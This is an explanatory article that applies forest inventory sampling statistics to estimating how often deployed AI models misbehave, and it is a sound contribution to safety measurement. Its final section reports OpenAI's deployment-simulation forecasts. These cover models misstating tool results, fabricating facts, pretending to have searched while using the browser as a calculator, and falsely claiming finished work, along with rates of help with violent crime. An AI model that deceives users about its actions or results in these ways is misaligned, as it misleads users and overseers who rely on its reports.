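# Forest inventory sampling as a template for estimating how often an AI model shows a dangerous capability

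## What a forest inventory measures and the matching question about an AI model

A forest inventory estimates how much wood a forest holds, broken down by the species, size and age of the trees, by measuring a small sample of the land. Governments run national inventories to judge how much timber their forests can yield and, more recently, to report how much carbon those forests store. Each estimate comes with a sampling error, which is the part of the error that arises because crews observed only some of the land.

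Companies that release AI models have a similar problem. Users will give a large language model (a program that answers written requests and can carry out tasks on a computer) millions or billions of tasks. In a few of them the model may show a dangerous capability, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon or by breaking into a computer system. Nobody can read every response, and before release users have not received any. The question is whether a developer could estimate how often this happens from a sample, with a stated error, as a forester estimates timber.

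### From plots to a national total

Norway has the world's oldest national forest inventory, and *A century of National Forest Inventory in Norway* (Breidenbach, Granhus and colleagues, 2020) describes how it runs today. It has 22,008 permanent plots, most of them three kilometres apart on a grid. Each year staff check a fifth of the plots on aerial images and send a field worker to those that may have trees. Each plot is a circle of 250 square metres, just under nine metres in radius. The worker records the species and diameter at breast height of every tree at least five centimetres thick, and measures the height of about ten.

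The inventory uses equations to estimate each tree's volume from its diameter and height, without felling it. It then converts each plot's volume to an amount per hectare, multiplies that by the area the plot represents (about 9 square kilometres in the lowlands, 27 in most of the mountains and 82 in parts of the far north) and adds up the results. The plots cover roughly 5.5 of the country's 324,000 square kilometres, but the standard error of the national timber volume is only about 1%.

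Such a small sample of land can give a precise estimate because precision depends on the number of plots and hardly at all on the size of the forest, as McRoberts, Tomppo and Czaplewski explain in *Sampling Designs for National Forest Assessments*, a guide for countries planning an inventory. The method does require choosing the plots at random or on a grid with a random start. If a surveyor draws 1,000 plots at random from a forest that contains 100 million possible ones, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of entering the sample, and calculating the error depends on knowing that chance. An expert who picks "typical" plots may get a good estimate, but nobody can calculate its likely error. Plots chosen for convenience also tend to lie near roads, where the forest often has a different history.

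Foresters learned this gradually. *Growing stock monitoring by European National Forest Inventories* (Gschwantner, Alberdi and colleagues, 2022) recounts that for centuries they surveyed forests stand by stand, often by eye, and added up the results. The vast, roadless northern forests needed a cheaper method, and Norway (1919), Finland (1921) and Sweden (1923) began national inventories based on samples. Norway set up its inventory during a heated debate about over-exploitation. An influential 1916 article had predicted the ruin of the forests and roughly estimated that harvests exceeded growth by 29%. The inventory found that harvests and growth were about equal, and put the standard error of the timber volume at 0.74%. Its crews had counted trees along strips ten metres wide and one to five kilometres apart, and its analysts treated the strip segments as randomly placed when they computed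 the early errors. The general theory came later. *Bayesian Analysis of Finite Populations under Simple Random Sampling* credits the statistician Jerzy Neyman with laying the foundations of inference from random samples in 1934.

### The terms and their counterparts

| Term | In a forest | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All the land in a region | All the tasks that users will give the model in a period of deployment |
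| Sampling frame | The map or list from which the surveyor draws the sample; land missing from it has no chance of selection | The log or list of tasks from which the tester draws |
| Plot | A small fixed area on which a crew measures every tree | One test task or one sampled conversation |
| Stand | A patch fairly uniform in species, age and structure | A family of similar tasks |
| Stratum | A class of land with a known or estimated share of the total (its weight) | A class of tasks with a known or estimated share of use |
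| Inclusion probability | The chance that a given plot enters the sample | The chance that a given task enters the sample |
| Volume equation | Turns diameter and height into wood volume | The grader: a model or person that labels a response as showing the behaviour or not |
| Total | Cubic metres of wood | Number of occurrences in the period |

A search found no published work that maps forest inventory terms onto AI models in this way, so the right-hand column is a proposal. Strata carry over easily if we know how common each class of task is. "Stand" is harder to carry over, because a forester can see where a stand of spruce ends, but it is much less clear what makes a family of tasks uniform.

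In both fields, the sampling frame can leave out part of the population. McRoberts and colleagues advise surveyors to map the land that crews cannot reach, exclude it, and make no claims about it. AI developers also cannot sample every conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the nearest thing so far to an inventory of a model's behaviour, draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their data, and it leaves out conversations with file attachments.

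Most safety testing is quite unlike a forest inventory. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and recorded whether each took its tasks from real operation, from a sample that represents real use, or from a designer. An inventory corresponds to the representative sample. The survey found that evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities generally design tasks to provoke the model, and often look for the worst case. That approach is reasonable for other questions, but it doesn't estimate how often a model shows a dangerous capability.

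### Frequency, capability and the chance of a single event

Someone who asks for a model's "risk profile" may want any of three things.

**Prevalence** is the share of deployment tasks or responses in which the behaviour occurs, and it is what an inventory estimates. It depends on the users as much as on the model. If nobody asks for help with a weapon, the prevalence of such help may be zero even if the model could provide it.

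Another is **capability**, or whether the model can do the thing at all when someone tries hard enough to elicit it. Papers on AI testing draw this distinction in different terms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. *PropensityBench* (2025) contrasts what models can do with what they would do if they had dangerous tools, and reports that the tendency to misuse those tools is largely independent of general capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that tests of a model's tendencies often mix them up with its capabilities, and that a single summary score changes with the mix of situations in the test.

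An inventory is poorly suited to measuring capability. A survey that finds no oaks does not show whether oaks would grow there if someone planted them. Kaur (2026) makes the corresponding point about AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. When a behaviour is rare, a model that is capable of it will pass a test almost as often as a model that is not, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. A harmful output that testers can reproduce is much stronger evidence that the model has it.

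The remaining quantity is the chance of **at least one occurrence** in n uses. If each use is an independent draw from the population and the prevalence is p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a prevalence of one in a million, the chance is about 0.1% in a thousand uses, 63% in a million, and more than 99.99% in ten million. For this reason, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) warns that a model may behave well throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A developer would care mainly about the prevalence of rude answers, but for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, the chance of even one occurrence may matter more.

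Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability of a prompt, which is the chance that the model produces the behaviour when it answers that prompt once. Prevalence, counted per response, is the average of these probabilities over the prompts in deployment. A prevalence of one in a thousand may mean that every prompt has a small chance of producing the behaviour, or that one prompt in a thousand produces it every time and the rest never do. A random sample with one response per prompt cannot distinguish these cases, though the second would be much easier to fix.

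The expected number of occurrences is prevalence times the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula to failure rates from each model's 9,000 responses to 90 prompts. The multiplication is sound, but the rate is an average that weights all 90 prompts equally, so it predicts failures in deployment only if real requests fail, on average, as often as those prompts do. A forest inventory is designed to supply a rate for the right population.

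### The error of a proportion, and what zero means

Prevalence is a proportion, and so is the forested share of a country. For a simple random sample of n units in which a share p has the property, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

McRoberts and colleagues give the example of 1,000 plots, of which 400 are forested. The estimated forest share is 40%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points and an 80% confidence interval of 38% to 42%. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 tasks at random and the grader flags 30 responses. The estimated prevalence is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points. That standard error is much smaller than the forest one in absolute terms, but it is 18% of the estimate, compared with about 4% for the forest share.

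For rare events, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events seen. To match the 0.74% error of Norway's first inventory, a tester would need to see about 18,000 occurrences, which at a prevalence of one in a thousand means some 18 million graded tasks. Wood is easier to estimate because so many plots have some. A developer would usually settle for much less precision, and for most decisions would need to know only whether the rate is nearer one in a thousand or one in a million.

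Often the tester will not see the behaviour at all. The estimate of p is then zero, and the formula gives a standard error of zero too, as if the sample had proved the behaviour impossible. The same problem occurs in *Periodicity in Steller's eider (Polysticta stelleri) population size and density*, a study of a rare duck in Alaska, where a year without sightings yields an estimate of zero birds with zero variance.

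The usual remedy is to calculate how high the true rate p could be before a sample with no events became surprising. The chance of no events in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use it to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in the trials suffered.

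So no events in 3,000 tasks leaves an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000. If the model then handles a million tasks, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about a thousand events. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tasks with no events. Kaur does the same calculation for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Seeing no events there gives a limit of about 1 in 174, and a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce that result 59% of the time.

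Foresters accept limits of this kind. In another example from McRoberts and colleagues, a rare forest type appears on none of 1,000 plots in a country of five million hectares. At 80% confidence, the country could still have 10,000 hectares of it.

The rule assumes independent draws from the population of interest. If the 3,000 tasks came from a different population, the limit applies to that population instead. Kaur is right that without some assumption linking test prompts to deployment, a clean test sets no upper bound on the deployment rate, because the behaviour might be concentrated in the requests that the test left out.

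### Design-based and model-based inference

Statisticians have two ways to justify the step from a sample to the whole. **Design-based inference** rests on the known random selection of the sample. **Model-based inference** rests on an assumed statistical model of how units resemble one another. (A "model" here is a set of equations about the forest, not an AI model.)

The national forest inventory of the United States is an example of a design-based inventory. *Spatial-temporal prediction of forest attributes using latent Gaussian models and inventory data* (May and Finley, 2025) describes how the Forest Service laid a grid of 6,000-acre hexagons over the country and picked one random location in each for a plot. The analysis treats the forest as fixed and only the plot locations as random, so the error measures how much the estimate would vary if the plots were placed again. This requires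 no theory of how trees grow or spread.

May and Finley wanted to know how the biomass of two National Forests, Colville and White Mountain, had changed over 20 years. Crews return to a given plot only every five to ten years, so any single year offers few measurements, and those do not form a proper random sample. May and Finley therefore took the plot locations and dates as given and treated the forest, rather than the choice of plots, as random, with places and years close together tending to be alike. This let them use measurements from a wide region to estimate biomass for one forest in one year, but the estimate depends on the assumed pattern of similarity. The simplest pattern was inadequate for their data. They suspect that the effects of logging and other local changes do not extend over long distances, and they built a version that separates local variation from regional variation.

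Sometimes there is little choice but to use a statistical model. *Leveraging national forest inventory data to estimate forest carbon density status* (2025) uses one for areas where plots are missing, or where every plot has a value of zero and the design-based variance cannot be reported. A tester who records no instances of a dangerous capability in a whole family of tasks is in much the same position.

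A 95% interval also means something different in each approach, as *Models to support forest inventory and small area estimation* (2023), a study of forest biomass around Tanana, Alaska, explains. A design-based interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true total in 95% of repeated samples. A Bayesian model-based interval has a 95% probability of containing the total, given the data and if one accepts the model.

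For an AI developer, the distinction is largely between estimating past and future behaviour. A random sample of last month's conversations supports a design-based estimate of how often the behaviour occurred that month, without any assumption about how conversations resemble one another. An estimate for an unreleased model must also assume that next month's tasks will resemble last month's, because the tester cannot sample tasks that users have not yet written. Forest inventories make a milder version of this assumption when they treat a forest as unchanged over a ten-year measurement cycle. The assumption is stronger for an AI model because users may change their tasks in response to its release.

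## How the United States forest inventory estimates totals from stratified plots

The Forest Inventory and Analysis program has surveyed U.S. forests since 1928. Its analysts sort the plots into strata, average the measurements within each stratum, and weight the averages by each stratum's share of the land. An AI tester could use classes of tasks as strata in the same way. For rare behaviours, though, most of the gain from stratifying would come from testing some classes much more than others. The forest program can't vary its sampling like this because its permanent plots are evenly spread.

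### From hexagons to a total

The program keeps one permanent plot in each of the 6,000-acre (2,400-hectare) hexagons that cover the country, regardless of what grows there or who owns the land. In *United States of America*, McRoberts and Miles (2016) describe how the program estimates totals from these plots. As in Norway, staff first check aerial photographs and record zeros for any plot that plainly has no forest. On the other plots, a crew measures the trees in four circles, each 7.3 metres in radius, which together cover about a fifteenth of a hectare. The program then uses equations to calculate the volume of each tree at least 12.7 centimetres thick. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Nationwide Forest Inventory* page, federal law keeps the exact plot locations confidential.

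The strata come from satellite images. A map gives every pixel a class, such as forest or non-forest, and each plot takes the class of the pixel at its centre. The weight of a stratum is its share of the pixels. If W_h is the weight of stratum h and ȳ_h is the average of its plots, the estimated mean for the whole area is

ȳ = Σ W_h ȳ_h,

and multiplying by the land area gives the total.

*Post-stratified estimation*, by Westfall, Patterson and Coulston, gives figures for a part of Arizona with 941 plots. The map classes 38.3% of the land as forest and 61.7% as non-forest. Plots in the forest class average 89.8 cubic metres of wood per hectare, and plots in the non-forest class average 3.3. The mean weighted by land share is 0.383 × 89.8 + 0.617 × 3.3, or about 36.4 cubic metres per hectare. There is one plot per 2,430 hectares, so the area is about 2.3 million hectares and holds roughly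 83 million cubic metres of wood.

About 12% of the land that the map classes as non-forest has forest on it, and a similar share of the land it classes as forest has none. These errors do not bias the estimate, because the same map sorts the plots and supplies the weights, but they limit how much precision the strata add. The forested share of this area is 41%, and the spread of the plot values implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points without strata and 1.0 with them. The strata therefore still reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a factor of 2.5. For wood volume the factor is only about 1.4, because one patch of forest can hold far more wood than another.

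McRoberts and Miles report that stratification can reduce the variance of area estimates by a factor of up to 5, and of volume estimates by a factor of up to 3, without extra fieldwork. They estimate the national volume on land that can produce timber at 29.9 billion cubic metres, with a standard error of 0.32%.

### The error when stratum sizes are left to chance

If a surveyor decides in advance to put n_h plots in stratum h, the variance of the stratified mean is

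Σ W_h² s_h² / n_h,

where s_h² is the variance among plots within the stratum. The American program cannot decide this in advance. Its plots stay where they are while cities grow, fields return to forest and new satellite maps redraw the strata. Analysts therefore assign plots to strata after the sample exists, which statisticians call **post-stratification**, and the number of plots in each stratum is partly a matter of luck.

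Scott, Bechtold and colleagues (2005), in *Sample-based estimators used by the forest inventory and analysis national information management*, set out the program's standard procedures, and Westfall, Patterson and Coulston use them to write the variance as

(1/n) Σ W_h s_h² + (1/n²) Σ (1 − W_h) s_h².

The first term is the variance if every stratum received exactly its proportional share of the n plots. The second is the variance added because the number of plots in each stratum is left to chance. This variation adds variance on average because a stratum loses more precision from having too few plots than it would gain from having the same number too many. The second term shrinks with the square of n, so it matters only in small samples.

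A stratum with very few plots has an unreliable mean and an even less reliable variance. The program's working rule is at least four plots per stratum, and analysts merge any stratum with fewer into a similar one. The usual textbook minimum is higher, at 10 or 20, but that is hard to meet because the program reports on areas as small as counties. With four to six strata and 20 plots in each, an area would need 80 to 120 plots, and only 37% of counties in the contiguous United States are large enough to have 80.

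To find a better minimum, Westfall and colleagues treated the plots in ten areas as complete populations and drew 10,000 samples at each of many sample sizes. The estimated means were correct on average even in very small samples, but the estimated standard errors were too small. They recommend at least 10 plots per stratum, with at least 25 plots overall for forest area and 75 for volume, which keeps the estimated standard error within about 3% of its correct value on average.

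For AI, the cause of the error matters more than the number 10. The error arises in strata where almost every plot has the same value and a few are very different. The usual example is the non-forest stratum, where most plots have no wood and an occasional one has a lot. A small sample tends to include only plots with no wood, which makes the stratum look perfectly uniform.

The same problem arises in every class of tasks when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour occurs in 0.5% of a class, ten tests will show none of it 95% of the time, and the class will then add nothing to the calculated error. A tester needs enough tests in each class to expect several occurrences.

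### Plots that crews cannot enter

Some landowners refuse access, and some plots are too dangerous to reach. In *A spatial and temporal assessment of nonresponse in the national forest inventory*, Westfall, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) found that crews failed to observe 9.8% of the plot area they set out to measure. Refusals accounted for 8.1 percentage points and hazards for 1.3. The total nonresponse rate exceeded 20% in some areas and was rising in 92 of the 194 survey units.

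Analysts drop a missing plot and average the others in its stratum. This has the same effect as giving the missing plot the mean of the measured ones, so the estimate is correct on average only if missing plots resemble measured plots. Losing 20% of plots raises the standard error by only about 12%. The bias that arises when missing plots differ from measured ones is more serious, because a larger sample does not reduce it.

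There is some evidence that missing plots differ from measured ones. Westfall, Schroeder and colleagues compared the two in four areas with high nonresponse, using a satellite measure of wetness that reflects how dense and mature a forest is. They found statistically significant differences in three areas, although one was slight. In the Californian area, refusals by private owners left too few plots in open blue oak woodland, while hazards on public land left too few in dense oak and pine. These errors may partly offset each other in a total, but they distort estimates for either type of forest.

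*A primer for nonresponse in the US forest inventory and analysis program* (Patterson, Coulston and colleagues, 2012) identifies a less obvious bias. Plots that staff can rule out from photographs are never missing, because nobody has to visit them. Suppose a stratum has 100 plots, 50 clearly bare in the photographs and 50 forested, and owners refuse access to 10 of the forested ones. Dropping those 10 leaves 40 forested plots out of 90, or 44%, instead of the correct 50%. The remedy is to use the 40 measured plots to represent all 50 that needed a visit.

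An AI evaluation that uses an automatic screen before expert review can make the same mistake. Suppose the screen correctly clears 9,900 of 10,000 conversations and sends the other 100 to experts. The experts label 80 of them, find the behaviour in 12, and never return the remaining 20. Dropping the 20 gives a rate of 12 in 9,980, or 0.12%. Applying the rate among the 80 to all 100 gives 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%. If all 20 missing conversations showed the behaviour, the rate would be 0.32%, and a cautious developer might report that figure as well.

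The AI counterpart of an inaccessible plot is a run that crashes or times out, a response that the grader will not label, or a task that the tester excludes as too hazardous to run. A crashed run should not be counted as safe. When the tested model declines a request, however, that is normally a valid result and should not be counted as missing, because the behaviour did not occur, just as a bare plot has no wood.

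Missing runs may well differ from finished ones. Long tasks are more likely to time out, and they may also give the model more opportunities to do something dangerous. Suppose that a fifth of the runs in a class don't finish, that the behaviour would have occurred in 30% of those, and that it occurs in 5% of the finished runs. The true rate is 10%, but a tester who uses only the finished runs will report 5%.

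Foresters can reduce the bias from missing plots by choosing strata within which missing and measured plots are likely to be alike. Private owners cause most of the refusals, so Goeking and Patterson (2013), in *Stratifying to reduce bias caused by high nonresponse rates*, added ownership to the strata for New Mexico, where many owners had denied access. A tester could similarly put long and short tasks in separate strata, but this works only if some of the long tasks finish.

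Patterson and colleagues advise against replacing a missing plot with a nearby one, because the replacement will probably resemble the plots that crews can already reach. Trying the same plot again makes more sense. Westfall and colleagues report that owners refused access to fewer than 1% of plots on three successive occasions, although not every plot had yet come up three times. For an AI tester, that would mean rerunning the failed task with a longer time limit rather than replacing it with one that finishes.

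### A rare behaviour in three classes of task

Suppose a developer can sort tasks into three classes and has the budget for 10,000 tests. Every test finishes, and the grader makes no mistakes. The developer does not know the true rates, which are as follows.

| Class | Share of use | Rate of the behaviour | Contribution to overall rate | Tests in proportion to use | Tests under Neyman allocation |
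|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% | 9,000 | 4,905 |
| Sensitive | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% | 900 | 3,460 |
| High-risk | 1% | 10% | 0.100% | 100 | 1,635 |
| All | 100% | 0.154% | 0.154% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A simple random sample of 10,000 tasks estimates the overall rate of 0.154% with a standard error of 0.039 percentage points, about a quarter of the rate. **Proportional stratification**, which divides the tests among classes in proportion to their size, lowers the standard error only to 0.038 percentage points.

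Stratification reduces the variance by a factor of only 1.07 here, compared with 2.5 for the forested share in Arizona. The forest map separates land that is 88% forest from land that is 12% forest, so a plot's class is a good guide to whether it has trees. But even when a task is classed as high-risk, there is a 90% chance that the behaviour will not occur. Almost all of the variance is therefore within the classes, and proportional stratification removes only the variance between them.

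If the developer draws tasks at random and classifies them afterwards, as the forest program does with its plots, the result is nearly the same. The extra term increases the variance by less than 1% with 10,000 tests, but would increase it by about 65% with only 100.

The larger gain comes from choosing where to test. If every test costs the same, the best choice is **Neyman allocation**, which gives each stratum a number of tests proportional to its weight times its standard deviation:

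n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_j S_j.

For a yes-or-no behaviour with rate p_h, the standard deviation S_h is √( p_h(1 − p_h) ). *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces the rule to Neyman's 1934 paper. In the example, the rule raises the number of high-risk tests from 100 to 1,635 and lowers the standard error to 0.018 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 46,000 tests to match that standard error.

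The ordinary class still receives almost half of the tests, although the behaviour hardly ever occurs there, because the class accounts for 90% of use and a small error in its estimated rate has a large effect on the total. When the behaviour is rare, the best intensity of testing rises roughly with the square root of its rate. The high-risk rate is 1,000 times the ordinary rate, so the developer should test high-risk tasks about 30 times as intensively.

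The developer uses the weights to correct for the imbalance in the estimate. The behaviour would appear in about 181 of the 10,000 tests, so without the weights the estimated overall rate would be 1.8%, almost 12 times too high.

To test one class more heavily, a tester must be able to identify its tasks before running them. Collecting 1,635 high-risk tasks from a random log would mean sorting about 163,500 conversations. That is reasonable if an automatic classifier sorts them and most of the effort goes into running the tasks or having experts grade them. It would be pointless if classifying a task took as much effort as testing it.

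### The danger of guessing wrong

Neyman allocation depends on standard deviations that nobody knows before testing. A developer could instead run the same number of tests in each class. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.020 percentage points, close to the optimum of 0.018. For rare behaviours, an equal split may be a sensible start when there are a few classes that differ greatly in size and risk, but it can do worse than proportional testing when the classes have similar risks.

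Overconfidence does much more harm. Suppose the developer believes the behaviour almost never occurs in ordinary tasks, gives them only 500 tests, and divides the other 9,500 optimally between the remaining classes. The true standard error is then 0.041 percentage points, slightly worse than without strata. The developer would probably not notice, because 95% of the time the behaviour would not appear in any of the 500 tests, and the usual formula would then give a standard error of about 0.010 percentage points. In most of the other cases it would appear once, adding 0.18 percentage points to the estimate and more than doubling it.

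The optimal allocation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 4,905 ordinary tests have a 61% chance of showing no occurrences. If they show none, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.013 percentage points instead of 0.018. By the rule of three, the ordinary rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would contribute 0.055 percentage points to the total. The developer should report that limit along with the standard error.

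Two recent studies tried unequal allocation on language models, though neither dealt with rare behaviours. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's score on a set of exam questions without grading every answer. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times, sorted the questions into strata by how much its answers disagreed, and used the disagreement to guess each stratum's standard deviation. With 70 graded answers, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with a simple random sample. A constant in their formula limits any stratum's sampling rate to about 1.7 times that of any other. The three-class example calls for a factor of 30, so it offers a larger gain but depends far more on guessing the standard deviations well.

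Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the risk in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, a study of how to spend a limited budget for human grading. They grouped the answers of 19 question-answering systems into strata by an automatic judge's score, then used the score to guess where human verdicts would vary and allocated the grading accordingly. Compared with proportional sampling from the same strata, this lowered the squared error for 13 systems and raised it for the other six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

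In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top-scoring stratum as almost certain to be supported by the evidence they cited, so the allocation rule cut that stratum from 25 human labels to five. People accepted only 77% of those answers, so the stratum should have received many more labels. A developer who is certain that ordinary tasks are harmless would make the same kind of mistake.

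One way to divide tests among classes is to run a small pilot and then adjust the allocation. *TS-Neyman* proposes a method that adjusts it continuously, and *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a related method for AI models that work on code, which sends more tests to strata with high or uncertain failure rates. But a pilot that happens to show no occurrences in a class will direct tests away from it, which is the wrong response if the result was luck. Liu, Zou and colleagues also found that, in one set of comparisons where they chose the allocation from a pilot and pooled all the labels, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. For a rare behaviour, it would be safer to set a minimum number of tests for every class and keep to it whatever the pilot shows.

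### Where weights for AI use could come from

So far we have assumed that the developer knows each class's share of use exactly. Foresters know each stratum's share of the land almost exactly, because a satellite map covers all the land and a computer can count the pixels. When Westfall, Patterson and Coulston altered the weights in their simulations, the estimates shifted with them and sometimes ended up far from the true mean.

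If a developer uses weight w_h when the true share is W_h, the resulting bias is

Σ (w_h − W_h) p_h.

Suppose that high-risk tasks are 2% of use and ordinary tasks are 89%. The true overall rate is then 0.254%, but a developer who still assumes that high-risk tasks are 1% of use will estimate 0.154% on average. This error of 0.1 percentage points is more than five times the standard error under Neyman allocation. Further tests will not reduce the error, but they will shrink the standard error and so make the wrong estimate look more certain.

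AI companies already publish statistics that resemble stratum weights. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies that used language models to match each conversation to a type of work. Anthropic and OpenAI each classified about a million conversations, and Microsoft classified about 200,000. Sampling error is not a problem at that scale. With a million conversations, the standard error of a 1% share is about 0.01 percentage points, and the effect on the overall rate in the example would be about 0.001.

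The categories are less suitable because these studies sort conversations by topic or type of work, which helps economists but may not separate dangerous tasks from harmless ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that one of OpenAI's categories, Practical Guidance, includes questions about both symptoms and religious practice. A safety tester would need a class such as "detailed laboratory work with pathogens", and would have to build and check a classifier for it. If the true share of that class were 1% and the classifier wrongly added one in 100 of all other tasks to it, the measured share would almost double.

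That error would not bias the estimate if the tester drew the test tasks from the same classified log, because the extra tasks would also enter the tests and lower the measured rate. For the same reason, errors in the forest map do not bias the inventory's totals. The error would bias the estimate if experts wrote the high-risk tests themselves and the tester then multiplied the rate on those tests by the share of tasks the classifier labeled high-risk.

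Conversations can also belong to several categories at once, whereas strata must not overlap. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, identified an average of 1.68 work activities per conversation in users' goals and 3.26 in Copilot's actions. The study splits each conversation fractionally among its activities. A tester could instead assign each conversation to the riskiest class it fits, so it counts only once.

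Coverage is another weakness. According to *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, classifies a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts. It gives a discount to users who agree to share data for analysis, but people who plan to misuse a model have a reason not to agree. If the data used to set the weights leaves them out, the weights will understate the class of prompts that matters most.

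The share of conversations devoted to each use also changes over time. In its March report on the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on its consumer site between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The company attributes part of the change to school holidays and part to an influx of casual users. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and found that personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The earlier studies in the series each sampled a single week, so they could easily have missed such a peak.

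Weights for AI use may therefore need updating every month, and a surge of interest in a dangerous subject could make them wrong within a day. For this reason, a developer should publish the estimated rate for each class along with the overall figure. If high-risk tasks grow from 1% to 2% of use, anyone can recalculate the overall figure without new tests, as long as each class still contains the same kind of tasks.

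## How OpenAI estimated misbehaviour rates from real conversations before release

A developer can draw test tasks at random from a log of real conversations to avoid estimating each class's share of use, because each class then appears about as often as it does in use. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among its current methods.

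In its one blind test, the method forecast most misbehaviour rates to within a factor of two. But overall it did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, and one forecast was 21 times too low.

### From a logged message to a forecast

OpenAI starts with conversations between users and a model already in service. It picks user messages uniformly at random and deletes the rest of the conversation after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply in a setting built to resemble the real product.

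Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list. The team adds any new kinds and settles the grading instructions for every category. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the resulting rates with the forecast. Grading mistakes should affect both similarly, so the comparison mainly tests the simulation.

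Every eligible message has the same inclusion probability, so the estimate needs no weights and its sampling error follows from the ordinary formula for a proportion. Because the sampling unit is a message, a conversation with 30 user messages is 30 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation and its predecessor wrote the earlier ones, so the simulation could miss behaviour that develops over several of the new model's replies. The team tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

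The study covers about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful ways of treating the user, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include falsely claiming to have finished work.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made its forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The GPT-5.4 forecasts discussed below come from this second set.

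### How close the forecasts came

The simulation was best at predicting the direction of change. Across three releases, the rate of a category of disallowed content rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. The team's comparison method, Challenging Prompts, used real prompts that had drawn misbehaviour from earlier models and got seven right. Three of its six misses were for extremism, where every model's unsafe rate on those prompts was 0.0%, so the results showed no direction of change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

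Prompts chosen because they have caused trouble are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in real use. GPT-5.4 gave hateful replies to 5.7% of the challenging prompts but in only 0.039% of real use, an almost 150-fold difference. The team fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models to convert one rate into the other. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts, and the fitted line forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies in real use. The simulation forecast 12.0 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 11.4.

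The results for GPT-5.4 include some striking successes and failures:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

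"Lying about tools" means the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. The simulation forecast that the rate of this would triple, and it did. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast a sharp fall in this rate, but it more than tripled.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation reflects some behaviours always being far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with measured rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

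OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, reusing the old rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5. In five of the 20 categories, the simulation was off by more than a factor of two, compared with seven categories for the old rates. But its largest error was 21-fold, while the largest error from the old rates was about fivefold.

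In its formal test, the team scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the counts that followed. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the test gave no evidence that it forecasts better (p = 0.66). Common behaviours have the most effect on this average. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining loss.

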